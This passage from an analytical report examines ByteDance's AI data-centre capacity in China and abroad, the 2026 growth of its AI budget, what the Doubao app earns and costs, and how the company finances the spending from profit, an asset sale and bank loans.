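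The plan includes six data-centre buildings. Data Center Dynamics reports 12,604 server cabinets of 12 kilowatts each, while The Korea Times (2025) reports 15,604, so one figure probably has a wrong digit. These counts imply 151 or 187 megawatts, enough for roughly 84,000 or 104,000 H100-equivalents at the Ulanqab rate.

The 4.5 billion yuan can't include that many AI chips. It comes to at most about $4 million per megawatt, compared with about $35 million for the hardware alone in ChinaTalk's example. It probably covers the buildings and their equipment.

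This money counts as capital expenditure because ByteDance owns the site. But the whole sum is less than 3% of the 2026 budget, and ByteDance may have spent much of it earlier. Baxtel, a data-centre directory, lists one building at the centre as completed in 2026 and already operating. iFeng Tech reports that ByteDance also rents space near Datong from another operator, ChinData.

Datong is better evidence for the usual explanation than Ulanqab, because ByteDance's ownership of the site is documented and the press accounts connect it to Doubao. But Datong has much less capacity than ByteDance rents.

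### Which inference can run far from users

A signal takes about 4.2 milliseconds to travel from Ulanqab to Beijing and back, according to Wallstreetcn. For a user in Guangzhou, about 2,000 kilometres away, the minimum round trip is about 20 milliseconds. Two of ByteDance's services have to generate at least 25 and 50 tokens a second for each user, which allows 40 and 20 milliseconds per token respectively. For a text chatbot, the trip mostly delays the start of the answer, because the server can send later tokens without waiting for a reply. This delay matters even less for a video that takes minutes to generate.

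Distance becomes a problem when a task requires many exchanges of data between sites. If a model had 60 layers and its chips in Ulanqab had to exchange data with chips in Beijing at every layer, the network delay alone would add a quarter of a second per token. A company can therefore run a complete copy of a model in a remote data centre, but splitting one copy between two cities isn't practical.

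Some services also have to respond very quickly. A voice assistant has to recognise that someone has stopped speaking, prepare a reply and turn it into sound before the pause feels awkward. Self-driving cars have to respond even faster. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) describes an official plan in which eastern cities handle urgent requests, while storage and model training move west.

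Opinions differ on where ordinary inference belongs. According to Caixin Global, Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud sees training moving west for cheap power and inference moving east to be near users. *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua in Global Times, presents Ulanqab as suitable for both training and real-time inference. iNews24, citing the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that companies compromise by putting less demanding inference in remote areas and the rest near cities.

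The delay figures support Xinhua's view for Beijing and for most text chat elsewhere. Ulanqab's location is therefore weak evidence that ByteDance uses it only for training. VNET's description of its own campus is better evidence.

### Capacity abroad

ByteDance's foreign sites mostly train models or serve TikTok and other customers outside China, so they should be treated separately from the capacity that serves Doubao's users.

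| Location | What is reported | Likely use |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips; main tenant of a Bridge Data Centres campus | Training and foreign customers |
| Thailand | Planned expansion | Unclear |
| Pecém, Brazil | 200 megawatts for servers in the first phase, on a long lease | TikTok users outside Brazil |
| Norway | Rented from Green Mountain | Probably TikTok in Europe |
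| Finland | Work with Hyperco and DayOne | Probably TikTok in Europe |

Malaysia matters most for Doubao. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts the project's cost at $2.5 billion. The chips' combined peak arithmetic speed equals that of about 80,000 H100s, roughly eight times that of the H200s ByteDance had received in mainland China by August. According to the article, Chinese companies commonly train models in Southeast Asia and then run them in China on Chinese chips.

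ByteDance is more likely to bring the trained model into China than to send Chinese users' conversations to Malaysia, because China restricts exports of personal data. In principle, a data centre there could respond quickly enough for text chat. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) names ByteDance as the main tenant of Bridge's MY06 campus in Malaysia but doesn't say what the company runs there.

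ByteDance's data centre project in Brazil has a much weaker connection to Doubao. The first phase, at the port of Pecém, will serve TikTok users abroad and will not train AI models, according to Huxiu's *字节在巴西找到乌兰察布* (2026). The location offers tax breaks for exporting computing services. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026) reports that the company is considering a larger second phase and a separate site for Brazilian customers.

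Data Centre Magazine says the Brazilian campus will eventually cost $39 billion and reach nearly 1 gigawatt. If both figures describe the same project, its cost per megawatt is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Ulanqab. That would suggest the campus will house many AI chips for TikTok, which could use them to recommend videos or generate content without training any models.

Everlyn and colleagues expect large Chinese technology companies to double their leased capacity abroad between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, which implies a combined total of about 2 gigawatts in 2026. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* (2026) mistakenly gives 4 gigawatts as the current figure. Everlyn and colleagues' estimate understates Chinese companies' foreign computing because it leaves out hundreds of thousands of chips that they rent from Western cloud providers.

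If the November 2026 US rule forced ByteDance to move its Malaysian training to China, replacing the 36,000 B200s would take about 150 megawatts at the Ulanqab rate. ByteDance could probably find the space within a year, but getting replacement chips would be much harder.

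## Weighing other reasons for the spending, and who pays

In May 2026 ByteDance raised its AI budget for the year from 160 billion yuan to more than 200 billion, and by the end of the month it was discussing as much as $70 billion. Growth in Doubao's usage could account for the first increase, but the second is too large and too sudden for usage to be the main reason. Doubao's users pay for very little of the spending. ByteDance's AI revenue was at an annual rate of about $4 billion in July, so most of the money has to come from advertising, e-commerce and loans.

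### How the budget grew in 2026

| Date of report | Spending planned or discussed for 2026 | Latest daily token total |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 160 billion yuan | Over 50 trillion |
| 9 May 2026 | Over 200 billion yuan | Over 120 trillion (end of March) |
| 27 May 2026 | Up to $70 billion (about 470 billion yuan) | Over 120 trillion (end of March) |
| 19 August 2026 | Up to $70 billion, still under consideration | Over 180 trillion (June) |

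The budget did not grow in proportion to usage. Daily token use roughly doubled between December and March, but the plan Feng reported in May was only about 25% larger than December's. Eighteen days later, the highest figure under discussion was more than double the May plan, although daily use had probably grown by less than 10% in the meantime.

Usage could still explain the spending, because a company buys chips for the traffic it expects. A better check is how many tokens each increase would serve. At Epoch AI's cost of about $68,000 per H100-equivalent, and with 1,800 H100s for each trillion daily tokens, another 40 billion yuan would cover about 48 trillion tokens a day. If usage had kept growing at its 2025 pace from 50 trillion in mid-December, it would have reached about 100 trillion by the end of March, but it passed 120 trillion. The first increase is therefore about the right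 size for a company that had underestimated demand and expected the gap to widen.

By the same calculation, $70 billion would buy about a million H100-equivalents, which could handle another 570 trillion tokens a day, more than three times the entire June load. The growth projected earlier for all of 2026 would require 425,000 to 615,000 H100s, costing $29 billion to $42 billion. Lower utilisation or a larger model could account for the difference, but utilisation and model size are unlikely to have changed much in 18 days.

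Part of the jump in reported spending may come from a change in definition. Bloomberg described $70 billion as more than double ByteDance's capital spending in 2025, but it is more than three times the 150 billion yuan (about $21 billion) that the Financial Times gave for AI infrastructure that year. Bloomberg's total probably includes spending that the other figures leave out, so subtracting one of them from it could overstate the increase.

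ByteDance may never have approved the larger sum. 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from August, describes the company as still considering it. ByteDance had also discussed spending $100 billion in 2027 if the economy and its business held up. The article doesn't list usage as a condition, though good business conditions could include it.

### Other reasons to buy chips

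Each of the rival explanations predicts a somewhat different pattern of spending.

| Explanation | What ByteDance's spending should look like |
|---|---|
| Doubao usage | Mostly inference chips, bought slightly ahead of traffic |
| Training new models | Large clusters of the best chips, bought ahead of new models |
| Recommendation and advertising | Steady growth, in line with activity on Douyin and TikTok |
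| Dearer memory | A bigger budget for the same number of chips |
| Fear of export controls | Purchases bunched before new rules, with some chips in storage |
| Beijing's wish for Chinese chips | A different mix of suppliers, not necessarily a larger total |
| Rivalry | Increases that follow competitors' budgets |

Training explains part of the spending. Yang's *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that heavy spending in the second half of 2025 went on chips, model development and computing for both training and inference, but who did not say how it was split. ByteDance has also chosen an expensive way to train. 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元* reports that in July 2026 the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, told an internal meeting that it would not use distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone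 else's. Zhang accepted that this could leave ByteDance behind its Chinese rivals for a while. 财联社 reports that Zhu Wenjia, who works on post-training ByteDance's models, similarly argued in December that shortcuts now could keep a company from reaching the upper limit of intelligence.

The final training run for a model costs little compared with the budget. 高 and 陈 (2026), in *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%*, an article for the Chinese outlet LatePost, cite an industry insider's estimate that one complete training run for the video model Seedance 2.0 costs several hundred million yuan. Language models may cost three to five times as much to train overall, because companies release more versions and train them for longer. Even if "several hundred million" means 900 million, five times that is 4.5 billion yuan, less than 3% of the original budget. However, experiments and failed runs can cost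 far more than the final run, and a company that owns its chips has to buy the whole cluster even if each run uses it for a few weeks. Training could make up most of the budget only if these other costs are large.

The share of spending that goes to recommendation systems, which choose the videos and adverts people see, is the hardest to estimate. These systems also use AI chips, but their work doesn't add to the Doubao token total unless they call a Doubao model. Press accounts of the December plan listed advertising tools among the intended uses but gave no amount for them. ByteDance's revenue grew by about 30% in the first half of 2026, with a large contribution from TikTok's advertising and e-commerce abroad, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). Growth like that could justify a large and steadily rising budget for recommendation,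 but it is a much weaker explanation for why the spending total under discussion more than doubled in under three weeks.

Memory prices are the only one of these causes that one of Feng's sources explicitly named for the first increase, alongside ByteDance's growing commitment to AI. If memory made up a fifth of the cost of the equipment in the December plan, a doubling of its price would make the same equipment cost 20% more. That would use up most of the 25% increase and leave little for extra chips. But memory prices can't explain the later figure, because on the same assumption they would have to rise to more than ten times their December level to take the bill from 160 billion to 470 billion yuan.

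Fear of export controls explains ByteDance's purchases in 2025 better than those in 2026. The company hoarded Nvidia chips in 2025, but by August 2026 Washington and Beijing between them had let only about 10,000 H200s reach it in mainland China, which left few to stockpile. The motive may still have shaped the plan, because the reported 100 billion yuan for Nvidia chips depended on whether the company could buy H200s, with no mention of token usage. 高 and 陈 write that Doubao would consume even more computing if ByteDance could get more Nvidia chips for training and more Chinese chips for inference. If so, usage depended partly on how many chips ByteDance had.

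Beijing's preference for domestic chips is one reason Chinese suppliers got a larger share of the 2026 budget. It mainly changes who gets the money, though it could raise the total if those chips cost more for the same work. The shift also weakly supports the usage explanation, because Chinese chips are better suited to inference than to training. 高 and 陈 add that these chips especially suit video generation. Unlike a language model, a video model can process a large batch together and doesn't depend as much on fast connections between chips.

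Rivalry best explains the $70 billion. Bloomberg described the aim as leading the Chinese AI market and challenging the top American companies abroad. Spending $70 billion would have more than doubled ByteDance's 2025 total, and other Chinese companies were expanding at a similar pace. The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to increase their spending on AI infrastructure by 103% in 2026, to 932 billion yuan (summarised in Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). ByteDance isn't listed, so it presumably isn't one of them. Its December plan was only about 7% above its 2025 spending, and its May plan was about a third above.

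ByteDance also had reason to feel pressure from competitors. 董 writes that Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and DeepSeek had released models that came close to the best in the world at programming and agent tasks, and that ByteDance had fallen somewhat behind. The American companies Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to a combined $725 billion in 2026, an average of about $180 billion each, so even $70 billion from ByteDance would be well under half that average.

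Similar budgets don't prove that rivalry drove the spending. If demand for AI agents and video was rising across China, every large provider would buy more chips, even if it ignored the others. ByteDance's sudden increase in spending is better evidence of rivalry, since demand for tokens didn't jump in the same way.

### What the Doubao app earns and costs

In the first half of 2026 the Doubao app earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from commissions on things people bought through it, according to 高 and 陈. The app had more than 200 million daily users, so it earned less than half a fen (0.005 yuan) per user per day.

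The two reporters estimated that running the app cost tens of millions of yuan a day by May, based on Volcano Engine's published prices, its profit margin on the Doubao models and how people use the app. They also write that Seedance's revenue, which had passed 1 billion yuan a month, roughly covered the app's computing costs. That puts the cost at about 33 million yuan a day, or 12 billion a year. Each daily user would then cost about 0.17 yuan a day, more than 30 times what they bring in.

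Ordinary text chat is a small part of that cost. 高 and 陈 estimate it at a few fen per user a day. In the middle case of the earlier chat estimate, 20,000 tokens per user a day at 1.96 yuan per million tokens would cost about the same, 0.04 yuan, or about 8 million yuan a day for all users. The two estimates aren't independent, because both rely on Volcano Engine's prices, but they suggest that about three-quarters of the app's cost comes from reasoning, image recognition, and voice and video calls. These features can take several times, or even tens of times, as much computing as text.

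The 12 billion yuan also gives a rough upper limit on the cost of the app's equipment. ByteDance spreads the cost of equipment over four years as depreciation, so if the whole 12 billion were one year's depreciation, the equipment would have cost 48 billion yuan. The equipment cost less than that if the 12 billion includes electricity and rent. Even 48 billion is less than a third of the original 2026 budget of 160 billion yuan, and ByteDance bought some of the equipment before 2026. The app alone therefore can't explain most of the budget, although the Doubao models are also used heavily outside the app.

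Shopping is one of two ways ByteDance has tried to earn money from the Doubao app, but users were buying only about 10 million yuan of goods a day through it. Even at a generous commission of 10%, sales would have to rise 33-fold to cover the app's running costs. Gao and Chen argue that people shop partly for the pleasure of browsing, which a chatbot removes.

The other is subscriptions. By 10 June 2026 ByteDance was testing a professional edition with three tiers, priced from 68 to 500 yuan a month, DoNews reports. Volcano Engine's president said later that month that the free service would continue, according to a headline on the technology site ITBear. About 15 million subscribers on the cheapest tier would bring in 12 billion yuan a year, enough to cover the app's running costs. Those subscribers would be only about 7% of daily users, but this estimate leaves out app-store fees and the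 extra computing they would use.

Getting 7% of users to pay may be difficult in China. ByteDance offers free novels, short dramas and music, which drew people away from competitors that charged for them. DingTalk, Lark and Tencent Meeting offer companies free basic video meetings. DeepSeek's chatbot is also free, and many people already find it good enough, so a paid version of Doubao has to be clearly better.

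### What businesses pay

Businesses pay much more than consumers do. CnTechPost reports that by March, new models and the popularity of AI agents had led Volcano Engine to raise its 2026 target for model-access revenue, which was originally just over 10 billion yuan. 高 and 陈 write that ByteDance's leadership later set goals of increasing this revenue tenfold and expanding abroad faster.

By July ByteDance was making about $4 billion a year from AI, the most any Chinese company had publicly claimed, according to *ByteDance tops China's AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026). *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026) describes the figure as an annualised rate for the large-model business. Companies usually calculate such a rate by multiplying a recent month's revenue by 12, so ByteDance had not yet received $4 billion and was probably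 earning about $330 million a month.

Seedance accounted for around half of this. Its annualized revenue was $2 billion in June, mostly from business customers. Its gross margin was 70%, with servers and inference costing about 3 yuan for every 10 yuan of sales. But growth had started to slow, and it still depended heavily on makers of short dramas.

At about 27 billion yuan, AI revenue would equal 17% of the original 2026 budget, about 13% of the May plan and 6% of $70 billion. These comparisons are a little unfair because chips last several years. If ByteDance spread the original 160 billion yuan over five years, the cost would be 32 billion a year. AI revenue at July's rate would still fall short of that, even before counting electricity, staff or equipment bought in earlier years.

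The annual cost depends heavily on how long the equipment is assumed to last. Over three years instead of five, it would be 53 billion yuan a year, or about twice the revenue. Accountants and investors disagree about how long an AI chip remains useful, since much better ones come out every year or two. Seedance's 70% margin also depends on the assumed lifetime, because most of its costs come from chips and data centres that ByteDance owns, according to 高 and 陈.

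### Why reports of ByteDance's 2025 profit conflict

Since AI revenue doesn't cover the spending, the rest of the company has to. How easily it can depends on its profit, and the published 2025 figures seem at first to contradict each other.

| 2025 net profit | Origin | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About $50 billion | Bloomberg, December 2025 | Projection from the first three quarters |
| $42 billion, up 27% | The Information, September 2026 | Full year, accounting basis not stated |
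| Down more than 70% | Chinese press, April 2026 | International accounting standards |

The first figure was a forecast. Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) reported that the company had made about $40 billion in the first three quarters. The second comes from people who had seen the full-year results, according to IT之家's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026).

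Many accounts blamed AI spending for the 70% fall in ByteDance's 2025 profit, and CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026) called it the primary cause. Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin business, disputed this. He said the fall came mainly from changes in the cost of preferred stock and options and didn't reflect how the business was doing, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026). The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending* reports him as saying that, excluding those changes, both revenue and profit had grown.

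A familiar problem with private companies is that they can report a large loss because they have become more valuable. Their investors often hold preferred shares, which may give them the right to convert the shares or sell them back. International accounting standards can require the company to treat such shares as debt and record a loss when their value rises, even though no cash leaves the company.

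A rough calculation supports Li. index.vn's *ByteDance's 2025 net income could fall by up to 70%* gives a profit of about $33 billion for 2024, so a 70% fall would be about $23 billion. Spending on chips reduces profit gradually, through depreciation. If ByteDance spent 150 billion yuan evenly over 2025 and wrote the equipment off over five years, depreciation would have reduced that year's profit by about 15 billion yuan, or $2 billion. Spending on research and rented computing reduces profit in full in the year it is spent, but it would have had to rise by around $20 billion in a year to explain the rest of the fall.

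Increasing the same $33 billion by 27% gives The Information's $42 billion. The two reports are therefore compatible if underlying profit rose by about a quarter while profit under international standards collapsed.

The gap between $42 billion and $50 billion is harder to explain. If ByteDance's profit was $42 billion for the year and, as Bloomberg reported, $40 billion for the first three quarters, it made only $2 billion in the last quarter. A sudden increase in AI costs could explain part of that, but Bloomberg's sources were more likely using a more generous measure of profit. $42 billion is the safer figure for judging what ByteDance can afford.

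### How ByteDance pays for it

ByteDance's net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, while revenue rose about 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Revenue was about $120 billion, slightly more than Meta's. Douyin still brought in the largest share, and more than 30% came from abroad, almost all from TikTok.

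*因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that ByteDance's profit fell to about 16.7% of revenue in the first half of 2026, from 21% in 2024. At the 2024 margin, ByteDance would have made about $25 billion in the half-year, $5 billion more than it did. That difference is a rough measure of how much AI reduced profit, although other expenses, such as TikTok's expansion in e-commerce, could account for some of it.

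At its first-half rate, ByteDance would make $40 billion in 2026. That would cover the original $23 billion budget and May's $30 billion plan, but not $70 billion. Bloomberg reported in May that 2025 profits would pay for much of the larger sum.

ByteDance has also been raising money elsewhere. 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, reports that it sold Moonton, the main asset in its games business, for $6 billion. It also borrowed $29.6 billion from banks, after first seeking $20 billion. The sale, the loan and a year's profit add up to about $76 billion. On paper, that is enough to cover the $70 billion. The total is only a guide, because profit isn't the same as cash and the loan is for general corporate purposes. ByteDance used part of its previous big loan, of $10.8 billion in 2024, to refinance an older one.

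ByteDance will initially pay 0.68 percentage points above a standard dollar interest rate on the loan, compared with 0.85 points on its earlier foreign borrowing. It has three years to repay, which it can extend to five. The low rate shows that the banks expect ByteDance to repay them, but it could do that from advertising profits even if Doubao never made any money, so the rate is weak evidence of what the banks think of the AI business.

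### Investment ahead of income, or subsidised demand

ByteDance may be spending this much while AI revenue is so low because it is investing before the income arrives, as technology companies often do. Alternatively, much of the Doubao usage behind the spending might disappear if ByteDance charged for it.

ByteDance's history supports the first reading. Its news app, Toutiao, was increasing its advertising revenue along with its audience within two years of launch. 高 and 陈 write that the video app Kuaishou waited longer to sell advertising systematically and found it much more expensive to catch up. Doubao already has the audience, and it could cover its costs while earning much less per minute of use than Douyin does.

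These figures are rough. ByteDance made about $140 billion in China in 2025, or 2.6 billion yuan a day. 高 and 陈 put Douyin's audience at more than 800 million people a day, watching for two hours each. If all the domestic revenue came from that viewing, it would be about 2.7 fen a minute. If people use Doubao for 15 to 20 minutes a day, as the same article assumes, it costs about 1 fen a minute. To cover that, it would need to earn a little over a third as much per minute as Douyin. Going by QuestMobile's data, people use it for only about nine minutes a day, which would raise the share to two-thirds. Both shares are too low, because some of the domestic revenue comes from products other than Douyin. Adverts may also work less well in a chatbot, where people usually arrive with a question and leave once they have an answer.

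The business side gives more support to the view that the spending is an investment. Volcano Engine's customers pay more than it costs to serve them, and its revenue from them grew about twelvefold in a year. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, launched in May 2025 and reached annualized revenue of $2.5 billion by February 2026. 高 and 陈 report that senior ByteDance staff visited Anthropic in the spring, and that ByteDance soon began moving AI resources from consumer products to business ones. It also expanded the team that checks training data from about 1,500 people to more than 3,000, to clean data for its programming model.

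That shift can also support the second reading, since it suggests that ByteDance was losing confidence in getting consumers to pay. By the middle estimate, businesses bought only about 7% of the Doubao models' tokens in the first half of 2026, and nobody outside ByteDance paid directly for the rest. Some of those tokens may still earn money, for example by helping to sell adverts on Douyin, but the token total doesn't show how much people would use the models at a price that covered the cost. According to Semafor's *ByteDance profit falls on AI spending* (2026), Chinese technology companies have put more emphasis on gaining users.

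Rhodium's September 2026 report makes a broader case for caution. It got wider attention in November, when the New York Times wrote about it. According to Stan, Rhodium found that revenue from the AI labs of the 13 listed companies would cover less than 8% of their AI infrastructure spending in 2026. Rhodium expects that spending to grow by almost another 30% in 2027, to more than 1.2 trillion yuan. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, compared the companies to someone "running on a treadmill that's speeding up and getting harder to run".

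Logan Wright, who co-wrote the report, thinks a shortage of money will probably limit China's AI industry more in the long run than a shortage of chips. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent already have negative cash flow, according to the New York Times. Alibaba was seeking to raise about $10 billion for AI infrastructure by selling shares.

ByteDance looks only a little better than these companies on AI revenue. Its $4 billion would be about 13% of the May plan, or 6% of $70 billion, though Rhodium may count revenue differently. ByteDance's advantage is its profit, which was still $20 billion every six months. It can afford to subsidise Doubao for years, so continued spending won't show whether the investment is working.

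Usage after ByteDance starts giving less away would be a clearer test. Doubao's users spent less time in the app in the quarter after the paid tiers appeared, but the free version was still available and ByteDance had removed some popular features, so the drop is poor evidence of how users respond to prices. ByteDance could run the test without charging anyone, by limiting how much each free user gets of features such as reasoning and video calls, which seem to account for most of the app's computing costs. The app might keep most of its users while needing far fewer chips, and ByteDance could use the spare chips to serve paying customers.
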